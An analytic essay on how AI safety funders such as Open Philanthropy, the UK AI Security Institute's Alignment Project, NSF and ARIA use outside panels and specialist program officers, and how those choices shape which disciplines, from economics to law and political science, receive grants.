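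NSF announced $10.9 million in awards that year. ExecutiveGov, a news site about the federal government, reported 11 projects, and all the examples it gave were in machine learning. Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, reports that members of one robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania took part in two of the projects. The number of applications does not appear to be public, so the success rate is unknown.

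Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million to its partnership with the NSF. The partnership did little for neglected disciplines, but it helped Open Philanthropy reach academics, which Ajeya Cotra had lacked the time to do. The NSF already had the application forms, the reviewers and the academics' attention. Outside judges can make up for a shortage of staff without changing the range of fields funded.

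### Economists on a technical problem

The UK AI Security Institute's staff tried to attract other disciplines to the Alignment Project. Their *Our priority research areas* arranges the project's call as a set of "discipline-specific questions" and suggests that readers go straight to their own field. CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research funder in the coalition behind the project, lists the eleven areas. Two have titles that name a discipline outside mathematics and computer science: economic theory, which shares its heading with game theory, and cognitive science. The other nine include cryptography, learning theory and interpretability. None of the titles mentions law, political science or history.

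Even the two exceptions invited work on a technical problem. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute's staff asked for incentives that would steer AI agents towards good behaviour. In *Cognitive Science*, they asked how to correct for the mistakes people make when rating an AI system's answers during training. The Alignment Project welcomed many methods but a narrower set of questions than the 2015 competition, whose organisers had asked economists about jobs and lawyers about liability, which are questions those scholars might have chosen for themselves.

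Political scientists could still apply, as the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) welcomed non-technical applications, including policy studies, that fitted the research priorities. Those priorities were stopping AI systems from taking dangerous actions and designing systems that don't attempt them, so most political science would have been hard to fit to them. Grants could not pay for lobbying. The institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* describes a separate programme on how well society can withstand AI-related risks, with 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each. A scholar of public institutions might have had a better chance there, but the grants totalled £4 million at most.

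The UK AI Security Institute's call partly reflected what its writers knew. They explained that they covered some areas in much more detail than others mostly because they or their collaborators had worked on them. They acknowledged in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that many of the questions concerned scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for people to check directly. Open Philanthropy's technical team had made a similar admission about its own call that year. But the institute's staff also tried to correct for the field's habits, and said in The Alignment Project's research agenda that they had focused on areas the AI safety community "currently underrates". This required someone who knew enough game theory, for example, to see what an economist could contribute.

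The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the winners' fields but gives no count for each. If each project is classified by the discipline of its lead researchers' university posts, at least two of the 60 are in economics. In one, Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are studying how rules, incentives and an AI system's memory shape its behaviour. *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026), from the Toulouse School of Economics, announces the other, by Smolin and Piotr Dworczak of Northwestern University. There may be more, because this count includes only projects that the institute or the winners' employers described.

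Some of the money went to people other funders had already funded. Maksym Andriushchenko, also a Coefficient Giving grantee, was one of three winners the ELLIS Institute (2026) announced. Their project is about whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them.

### Who turned the applicants down

More than 800 teams applied to the Alignment Project. The UK AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. According to its clarification document, the institute's own Research Sponsors judged the first stage, a panel independent of them reviewed the full applications, and a selection board made the final decisions. About 700 of the 740 unsuccessful applications, or 94 percent, therefore failed before the independent panel saw them, though a few of those probably broke the eligibility rules. The sponsors spent several weeks helping each shortlisted team improve its proposal, and the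 panel and the board then approved 59 percent of the shortlisted proposals.

The sponsors scheduled only a week for the first stage of review, which mattered most. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* gives 10 September 2025 as the deadline and 17 September as the date for first-stage results. Each application's three main answers could total up to 1,200 words. If one person spent half an hour on each application, 800 would take 400 hours, a full week's work for ten people. Whether or not the institute kept to its timetable, it had planned to judge most applicants on a quick first impression, and unfamiliar work does badly in such judgments.

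The scoring rule could make this worse. Each application had to pass on all five criteria, which the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes as relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver. Suppose a reader who knows the field would pass a good proposal on any one criterion 90 percent of the time, and a less certain reader would do so 75 percent of the time. If the five judgments are independent, the proposal would pass on all five 59 percent of the time with the first reader and 24 percent of the time with the second. The rule may have been looser than this, because elsewhere in the clarification document the staff say they evaluate these first applications "holistically".

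The fifth criterion may also have deterred newcomers. The institute said it welcomed researchers new to alignment, but it asked for up to five relevant earlier publications or other outputs and warned that people without evidence of successful work in the field were less likely to win.

The institute probably has the data to test the staff-expertise argument. Every applicant had to choose one research area on the form, so the institute could publish success rates by area for each stage. It could also ask economists and cognitive scientists to re-score a sample of the first-stage rejections in their fields, without telling them the outcome. If they rated many of those proposals above the ones that advanced, the sponsors had missed good work.

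### Did the panels widen the range?

| | Future of Life Institute, 2015 | NSF, 2023 | Alignment Project, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields in the call | Computer science, policy, law, ethics, economics, education | Machine learning safety | Mathematics, computer science, economics, cognitive science |
| Applications | Almost 300 | Not public | Over 800 |
| Winners | 37 | 11 | 60 |
| Money | About $7 million | $10.9 million | About £27 million |
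| Known winners from other fields | 6 in policy and strategy | None | At least 2 in economics |

In each competition, the winners' fields look much like the fields in the call. The 2015 panel funded policy projects that Open Philanthropy's staff would probably not have chosen, but the organisers had tentatively set aside a fifth of the money for policy before the panel saw any proposals. Economists won funding in the Alignment Project because they applied, and a section of the call was addressed to them. Panels can fund only the proposals they receive, and there is no sign that any of the three panels brought in a discipline the organisers had left out.

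A lack of staff expertise may do more damage when a funder decides what to ask for than when it reads the proposals. The 2015 competition suggests that this is easy to fix. The Future of Life Institute is headed by a physicist, Max Tegmark, but it still wrote sensible questions for lawyers and economists. Other funders can do the same with a few weeks of advice. To be confident that the legal proposals they receive are any good, however, they also need lawyers among the reviewers.

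Strategy could also explain the organisers' choice of fields, since an AI Security Institute staffed by historians might still have wanted mainly mathematicians and computer scientists.

### Delay, cost and conflicts of interest

Expert panels are slow to award grants. The 2015 competition took four months from the first deadline to the announcement. The AI Security Institute planned to notify winners by 19 November 2025, ten weeks after its deadline, but the ELLIS Institute's announcement came on 10 February 2026, five months after the deadline. Winners may have heard privately before then. By comparison, the median wait at the Long-Term Future Fund was about a month.

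Competitions also open only when the funder chooses. When the UK AI Security Institute announced the winners, it said that applications for a second round would open in the summer. It later said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to run other academic grants. A psychologist who first heard of alignment through the winners' announcements would have missed the chance to apply.

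Competitions also take a lot of the organisers' time. Howie Lempel, the program officer who handled the 2015 competition for Open Philanthropy, thought taking part had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth the substantial time he spent on it. He had reworked the budgets of about ten projects, partly because Musk's gift had to be spent evenly over three years and the shorter projects didn't fit that schedule. Many winning projects received only about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected a single graduate student to cost.

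Open Philanthropy also became more concerned about researchers who describe their existing work as AI safety to get a grant. To catch this, a panel needs experts from the applicant's discipline, who are the most likely to recognise old work under a new title, which the funder's staff may miss. It also needs the staff, who would object to such work, because the experts may not mind it if it is good by their discipline's standards.

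Eight of the 37 grants in 2015 went to people or organisations within the effective altruism community, so outside review didn't exclude insiders. Open Philanthropy thought the panel hadn't unduly favoured either mainstream academics or established AI safety researchers. But Open Philanthropy was in an awkward position, because one of its advisors sat on the panel, and Daniel Dewey, who helped to run the competition, later joined its staff and helped to assess the results. The Future of Life Institute was also asking Open Philanthropy for money while advising it on how many proposals deserved funding. Open Philanthropy found significantly fewer very strong proposals in the first round than the institute's poll of reviewers had implied.

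The UK AI Security Institute had firmer rules. It kept Research Sponsors off the final panel to avoid "advocacy bias", since they had helped to write the proposals. It could do less to limit the influence of the people who shaped the call. The institute lists seven expert advisors who guide the project's research focus, most of them in computer science or AI. One is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won a grant. The institute doesn't describe scoring applications as part of the advisors' job, so the grant is no evidence of favouritism in the decision, but people who help to choose a programme's subjects will often work on those subjects.

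The donors also had some influence. Each funder in the coalition could score applications by its own criteria, and the coalition includes Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI alone provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. An AI company might reasonably prefer research on making its models safer to research on how to regulate them.

### Judging the plan apart from the person

An applicant to any of these competitions had to notice a gap, design a project to fill it and be the right person to carry it out. Some people in AI safety proposed in 2026 that funders stop looking for all three in one person. Under the proposal, people who know a field well would decide which projects it needs and write the plans, and grantmakers would judge only whether a particular person could carry out a particular plan.

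A funder that accepts ideas and project leaders separately could have many more ideas to choose from if few people can supply both. Suppose one person in ten has an idea worth funding, one in ten could lead a project, and the two are unrelated. Among 1,000 people, 100 would have such an idea, but only 10 of them could also carry it out. Accepting ideas separately would let the funder choose from all 100, including those of a retired diplomat or a law professor who has no wish to start an organisation.

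The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, publishes *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of plans for ambitious AI projects. In January 2026 it opened a rolling call that lets anyone pitch a project, in 200 to 400 words, to speed up science, strengthen security or adapt institutions to advanced AI, even if they don't expect to lead it. The think tank then works with them to turn the idea into a concrete plan, publishes it, introduces them to philanthropic funders and helps to recruit a leader. An advisory panel supports the authors. The think tank pays $10,000 for each published proposal and $1,000 for a new idea that it publishes.

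A rolling call avoids the long wait between competitions, and lawyers and political scientists can easily see how their work fits under "adapt institutions". But the think tank's staff still choose which pitches to develop, so their knowledge matters in the same way a funder's does. The staff also say they are especially excited by people who plan to lead their own projects. This is reasonable, because a hired leader may care less about the idea or misunderstand it.

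Having one person propose a project and another carry it out suits some kinds of work better than others. One person can write a plan for a new auditing organisation and another can carry it out. In mathematics or history, the person who thought of the question is often the only one who can pursue it. Coefficient Giving's large grants for theory in 2026 seem to have depended heavily on who would do the research.

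The Institute for Progress also leaves the final decision to the philanthropists it introduces. A historian's idea would reach them as a finished plan with a named leader, and a generalist could check the budget and the leader's references, as they would for any new organisation. The generalist would still have to decide whether the history was sound, or trust the people who had selected the plan.

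## Specialist program officers

Outside reviewers and panels advise a funder, but its staff still choose the advisers and decide what to do with the advice. A funder can instead hire someone from the field it wants to support and let that person choose the grants. Open Philanthropy began doing this in 2015, though not for AI.

### A bet on one person

Open Philanthropy's first specialist program officer was Chloe Cockburn, a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union's campaign against mass incarceration. Her job was to recommend at least $5 million a year in grants for criminal justice reform. The staff admitted in GiveWell's *The process of hiring our first cause-specific Program Officer* (2015) that they knew less about the subject than most of the people they interviewed. They therefore looked for someone who knew many parts of the field and could compare them, rather than trying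 to judge whose strategy was best themselves.

Before the search, the interviewers had mapped the field's main organisations, funders and approaches through dozens of conversations. Many candidates had a concrete plan for one kind of work, such as ballot initiatives, but little to say about the rest. When a candidate left out something on the map, the interviewers asked about it to learn whether the candidate had considered and rejected it or didn't know about it. People who know little about a field can use this method to test someone who claims expertise in it, and it would work as well for a historian as for a lawyer.

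The staff still had doubts about Cockburn. They couldn't tell how effective her past work had been, and they weren't certain that she shared their goals. During a ten-hour paid trial, they gave her a paper arguing, against her own views, that longer sentences for many crimes might do more good than harm. They wanted to see how she would explain her disagreement, but they learned less from this exercise than from the rest of the trial.

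Karnofsky (2017), in *Projects, People and Processes*, argued generally for deferring to program officers. Officers who must persuade their superiors to fund each project tend to recommend grants that are easy to justify, so much of their knowledge goes unused. He wanted officers who would decide as he and Cari Tuna would if the two of them had more knowledge and time. But he found it very hard to evaluate people, and he worried that a trusted officer might favour friends. He also thought a funder who simply deferred to impressive people would end up in fields that were already popular.

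Open Philanthropy limited its program officers' discretion with what it called the 50/40/10 rule. The leaders had to understand and feel excited about at least half of an officer's portfolio. Another 40 percent could be grants they could imagine liking if they knew more. The officer could recommend the remaining 10 percent almost entirely on their own judgment. The rule restricts officers most in the fields that the leaders know least about. If the leaders could follow the case for only $2 million of a legal historian's proposals, the historian could recommend no more than $4 million in total, however good the rest were.

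Staff at Open Philanthropy later wrote that six years of working closely with Cockburn had taught them a lot about funding policy and advocacy, and that they expected to apply those lessons in other areas. A specialist can therefore improve generalists' judgment as well as supplement it.

### Why AI was different

In *Our Grantmaking So Far*, Toner wrote that a generalist could get to know a field with few organisations, while other fields needed someone who already had the knowledge and contacts. Her examples of such specialists were Cockburn and Lewis Bollard. Bollard came from the Humane Society of the United States to run the work on farm animals.

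Open Philanthropy at first thought the AI field was too thin to need a full-time person. By September 2015 the field was growing quickly, and Karnofsky (2015), in *Open Philanthropy Project Update*, thought it might need a specialist after all. Daniel Dewey began investigating the field on a trial basis and then became a program officer. In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Karnofsky expected the work to be too much for one person, so he and Nick Beckstead, both generalists, would also spend significant time on it. For biosecurity, by contrast, Open Philanthropy had advertised for "a recognized expert in the field" with substantial leadership experience (*Program Officer, Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness*).

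This was reasonable for AI safety as a field of its own, since hardly anyone had spent a career in it. But AI safety work also drew on law, economics and political science, which had thousands of experts in 2015. A generalist who learned about AI safety from its few organisations would have met very few of those experts. By Toner's criterion, those parts of the work needed specialists from the start.

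Open Philanthropy was looking for a specialist program officer in U.S. policy advocacy by October 2023, eighteen months before Melanie Harris joined the governance team. Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *Six Open Philanthropy staffers discuss OP’s new GCR hiring round* (2023), a public question session about the organization's vacancies, that it had been hard to find technical people who would rather make grants than do technical work.

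### A nuclear specialist at Longview

Longview Philanthropy, one of the five AI safety funders, also makes grants to reduce the risk of nuclear war, a field with many political scientists and former officials. Carl Robichaud, who leads this work, previously managed nuclear security grants for more than a decade at the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a large foundation. Open Philanthropy interviewed him in 2014 for its own study of nuclear policy (*Carl Robichaud, Program Officer, International Peace and Security Program*, 2014).

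Longview had a reason to enter nuclear security that was unrelated to Robichaud. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about half of all philanthropic money for the field, was winding down its programme. *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy* reports that Longview began considering grants in December 2021 and committed $1.6 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, mainly for policies that would make a conflict less likely to escalate into nuclear war. Robichaud was a Longview contractor when it announced the grant, so he may have had a say in it, but he did not start full-time until September 2022.

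The later grants look much like the first. The Carnegie Corporation of New York lists Longview among the backers of a $487,000 award to the same council for talks on keeping nuclear weapons out of space. Longview also helped fund a $317,500 study at the Center for a New American Security of how Russia might exploit a crisis elsewhere. Carnegie has long funded similar work, including research on stability among nuclear-armed states, for which it gave the Carnegie Endowment $500,000. Robichaud had helped to fund the mainstream of his field for ten years and, as one might expect, he kept Longview within it.

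Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* now puts the effect of AI on nuclear deterrence near the top of its priorities. Robichaud may have chosen this emphasis, but any AI safety funder entering nuclear policy might have done the same. His co-manager, Matthew Gentzel, had also worked on AI policy at OpenAI and for a U.S. government commission.

Robichaud's contacts probably made more difference than his choice of subjects. Longview formed a consortium with his former employer and other funders. It had committed $10.2 million by April 2025, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). Nearly 500 applicants entered its first round. The consortium considered more than $68 million worth of proposals promising and awarded $5.4 million.

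The nuclear field has specialists who can pick out good work but too little money to pay for it, the opposite of Coefficient Giving's problem in AI. Longview first expected to grant up to $10 million, but it withdrew that figure in December 2022 and began looking for new donors. Open Philanthropy contributed $500,000 over two years towards Robichaud's grantmaking, according to its *Longview Philanthropy — Nuclear Security Grantmaking*. Longview's decision to enter the field explains why it spends money on nuclear policy at all. Only one grant predates Robichaud's full-time start, so it is impossible to tell how differently a generalist would have spent the money.

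### Information security and China

Coefficient Giving recruits specialists on China and on information security, which includes protecting AI systems from theft and sabotage. In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a grantmaker there wrote that a colleague named Abbey had worked closely with Heron AI Security on a shortlist of the most pressing problems in the field, and that Heron had started new programmes to address them. One of Heron's programmes, the *Heron AI Security Fellowship*, places experienced cybersecurity professionals in small research teams for four months to work on securing advanced AI.

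The grantmaker helped to decide what the field lacked instead of choosing among proposals. A program like the fellowship can also bring in people who would never have applied for a grant. But the comment includes no sums or information about Abbey's training. Heron may have supplied most of the expertise, in which case a well-organised generalist could have done Abbey's part. Coefficient Giving's published totals combine security with other technical work, so readers can't tell from them whether security grants rose after a specialist arrived.

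Even less evidence is available on China specialists, since no grants traceable to one appear to be public. A China specialist could plausibly read sources and judge institutes that a generalist cannot. They could also come from history, political science or engineering, so a funder that hires for a topic may unintentionally bring in a neglected discipline.

Coefficient Giving decided that both topics mattered before it looked for people who knew them. If its spending on the topics grows, much of the growth will be due to that decision.

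### A programme built on one kind of mathematics

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gives its programme directors far more authority than Open Philanthropy gave Cockburn. A director designs a programme, chooses the projects and can cancel parts of it. ARIA also hired its first directors before it chose its fields. In *Stay bold, ARIA*, Gur (2026) recalls that the agency held an open call for directors because it expected talented people to find bigger opportunities than any strategic analysis would reveal.

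One of those directors, David Dalrymple, designed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) explains that he wanted to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper" that would keep other AI systems within agreed limits on a particular task, such as balancing an electricity grid. People would first write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what must not happen to it. An AI system would then produce a controller and a proof that the controller meets the specification in the model. A simple program can check such a proof, even though finding it may be very hard.

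The guarantee is only as reliable as the model, and a model of a real grid has to account for physics, software, chance and human behaviour. Dalrymple therefore funded research on mathematical languages that could describe all of these together. Of the 22 theory projects ARIA lists, six have some form of the word "category" in their titles, and three more use other terms from category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures relate and combine. The rest include work on learning theory, logic and the verification of neural networks.

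Dalrymple also funded people in fields far from mathematics. ARIA chose six teams from economics, law, policy, the social sciences and practical philosophy to study how society could govern the technology. That is a wider range of disciplines than the UK AI Security Institute named in its call, though ARIA's questions also came from a technical plan. Nora Ammann, who helped run the programme from the beginning, may have encouraged this breadth. ARIA says her background includes political theory and the philosophy of science.

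| Part of the programme | Original plan | By autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theory and software tools | Support the gatekeeper | Larger, and meant for many uses |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one nonprofit | Cancelled |
| Applications | Energy, clinical trials, telecoms | Cybersecurity first |
| Social and legal questions | Teams from several disciplines | Still part of the programme |

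The cancelled part accounted for about 30 percent of the budget. ARIA had paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals, due on 1 October 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ordinary AI models had improved so quickly that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. When he told a colleague that he would probably choose none of the applicants, the colleague asked why they didn't stop at once. The chief executive soon agreed to stop, and ARIA moved the money to the tools.

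Dalrymple dropped a large part of his own design when the evidence changed, so specialists don't always stick to their plans. But he dropped the part furthest from his mathematical expertise and expanded the part closest to it. He may well have been right, since better AI makes a proof-checking toolkit more useful, but a machine learning researcher in his post might have drawn a different conclusion from the same progress.

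ARIA limits how long one director can shape a programme. Directors typically serve three years, with a possible two more, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), and in spring 2026 Dalrymple handed over to Ammann. In her May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann no longer counts on an early international agreement to require gatekeepers and instead wants to make society more resilient, starting with secure software. She kept the commitment to category theory, which she calls a "bet". By then ARIA had already allocated all the money for theory and tools, so a successor from another school of thought would have had little left to redirect. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's current call pays teams to write critical software with machine-checked proofs while a separate team tries to break it.

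ARIA's decision to enter the field is hard to separate from its choice of director, because the idea of working in it came from him. Without Dalrymple, ARIA might have spent the £59 million on something unrelated to AI. His programme also shows how much it can matter who judges the proposals. ARIA was funding a large group of theorists by 2024, whereas Open Philanthropy's technical team was still holding conceptual work to a high bar in 2025. But the two funders had different purposes, and ARIA's theorists mostly work on verifying systems rather than on the alignment theory whose supporters felt neglected.

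### One school among several

A specialist may know one school of thought in a field much better than its rivals. Suppose a field has two schools with equally good proposals, and a generalist judges both with a noise of 2. A specialist has a noise of 0.5 in their own school and 1.5 in the rival one. With the noise model's bar at 1, these shares of proposals pass:

| Judge | Specialist's school | Rival school |
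|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Specialist who treats both schools alike | 13% | 3.6% |
| Specialist who raises the rival school's bar to 1.5 | 13% | 0.3% |

A fair specialist helps both schools, even though the rival one now looks badly neglected by comparison. But even a mild preference, such as raising the rival school's bar from 1 to about 1.25, leaves that school's proposals doing no better than they did with the generalist. A specialist could also be harsher on their own school, as the medical school's reviewers were, which would shrink the gap.

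Funders can reduce this risk when they hire. Open Philanthropy tested Cockburn's knowledge of the whole field and did not ask for a particular strategy. ARIA wants directors with their own vision, so it accepts more of the risk in return for a more coherent programme. That approach suits an agency with many directors, whose preferences may balance out, but it would suit AI safety less well if one person controlled most of the money for a discipline such as law.

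### Hiring only for fields the funder already values

Open Philanthropy chose its fields before it chose its specialists. Its *Key questions about philanthropy, part 2* describes how staff investigated many causes briefly and a few in depth, then selected those that were important, tractable and uncrowded. No funder can hire an expert in every field, but generalists who know little about legal history may underrate it and so never hire the legal historian who could have corrected them.

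Longview avoided this problem in nuclear security because MacArthur's departure was public and anyone could see the gap it left. Funders get no such signal about a discipline that has never had a major funder.

Muehlhauser had a related difficulty in AI governance. He said in the 2023 question session that he had put off hiring for several years because the team's strategy kept changing and a new person's job might disappear. He came to see this as a mistake and wished he had started hiring by 2021. He mainly regretted the work the team didn't get done, but someone with long policy experience might also have helped him settle the strategy.

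ARIA's open call is one way to address this problem, because applicants can propose fields that the agency's leaders have never considered. But the leaders still have to recognise a good director in a subject they don't know, and a bad choice commits them to a multi-year programme. A cheaper approach, similar to Dewey's trial at Open Philanthropy, would be to pay a historian, a lawyer and a political scientist for three months each to find the best opportunities in their disciplines, then compare the results before committing to any of them. Each would probably oversell their own subject, but the staff would have specific proposals to assess and could ask outsiders to check the strongest claims.

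### Experienced grantmakers or people who know AI safety

People in AI safety disagree about where new grantmakers should come from. Some want funders to recruit from other foundations because they think an experienced grantmaker already knows how to evaluate proposals, decide with little evidence, manage a portfolio and turn people down. They also think a grantmaker can learn the background in AI safety faster than a researcher can learn those skills.

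Karnofsky's experience partly supports them. His new program officers knew far more about their fields than he did, but at first he often had better-developed views on questions specific to philanthropy, such as how much more money an organisation could use. In the 2023 session, one staff member described learning on the job how to handle delicate power dynamics, say no and give tough feedback. Someone from an established foundation would already have those skills, and perhaps contacts in law, journalism or government that AI safety researchers lack.

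Others reply that this works for judging applications but less well for active grantmaking, where knowledge of the field matters more. Someone new to interpretability can check a budget and call references, but is unlikely to notice that nobody is working on an important problem. Coefficient Giving has been moving towards active grantmaking, which strengthens the case for hiring people who know the field. Open Philanthropy's early hires also suggest that it thought specialists could learn to make grants, since Cockburn and Bollard both came from advocacy organisations. However, its leaders spent a lot of time working closely with them, and Coefficient Giving's managers now have little time to train anyone.

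Robichaud's record can't settle the argument, because he was both an experienced grantmaker and a specialist in the field he joined. A better test would compare grants made by an AI safety researcher with those made by a veteran of nuclear or public health philanthropy who moved into AI safety with no background in it.

Commenters on Muehlhauser's appeal suggested a cheaper trial, in which many people start part-time with very small grants and the most successful gradually get larger budgets. This would let the two kinds of recruit compete on the same task. But it might miss people who are good at founding organisations, because that takes more time and money than a small grant allows.

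Neither kind of recruit would necessarily help the disciplines that critics think AI safety funders neglect. An alignment researcher, or a foundation officer who has spent ten years funding vaccines, may know no more about administrative law than the present staff do. A program officer who has funded legal scholarship or political research would know both grantmaking and one of these disciplines, but would need a colleague who understands AI. Longview sought a similar balance in 2022, when it advertised for a co-lead whose skills complemented Robichaud's.
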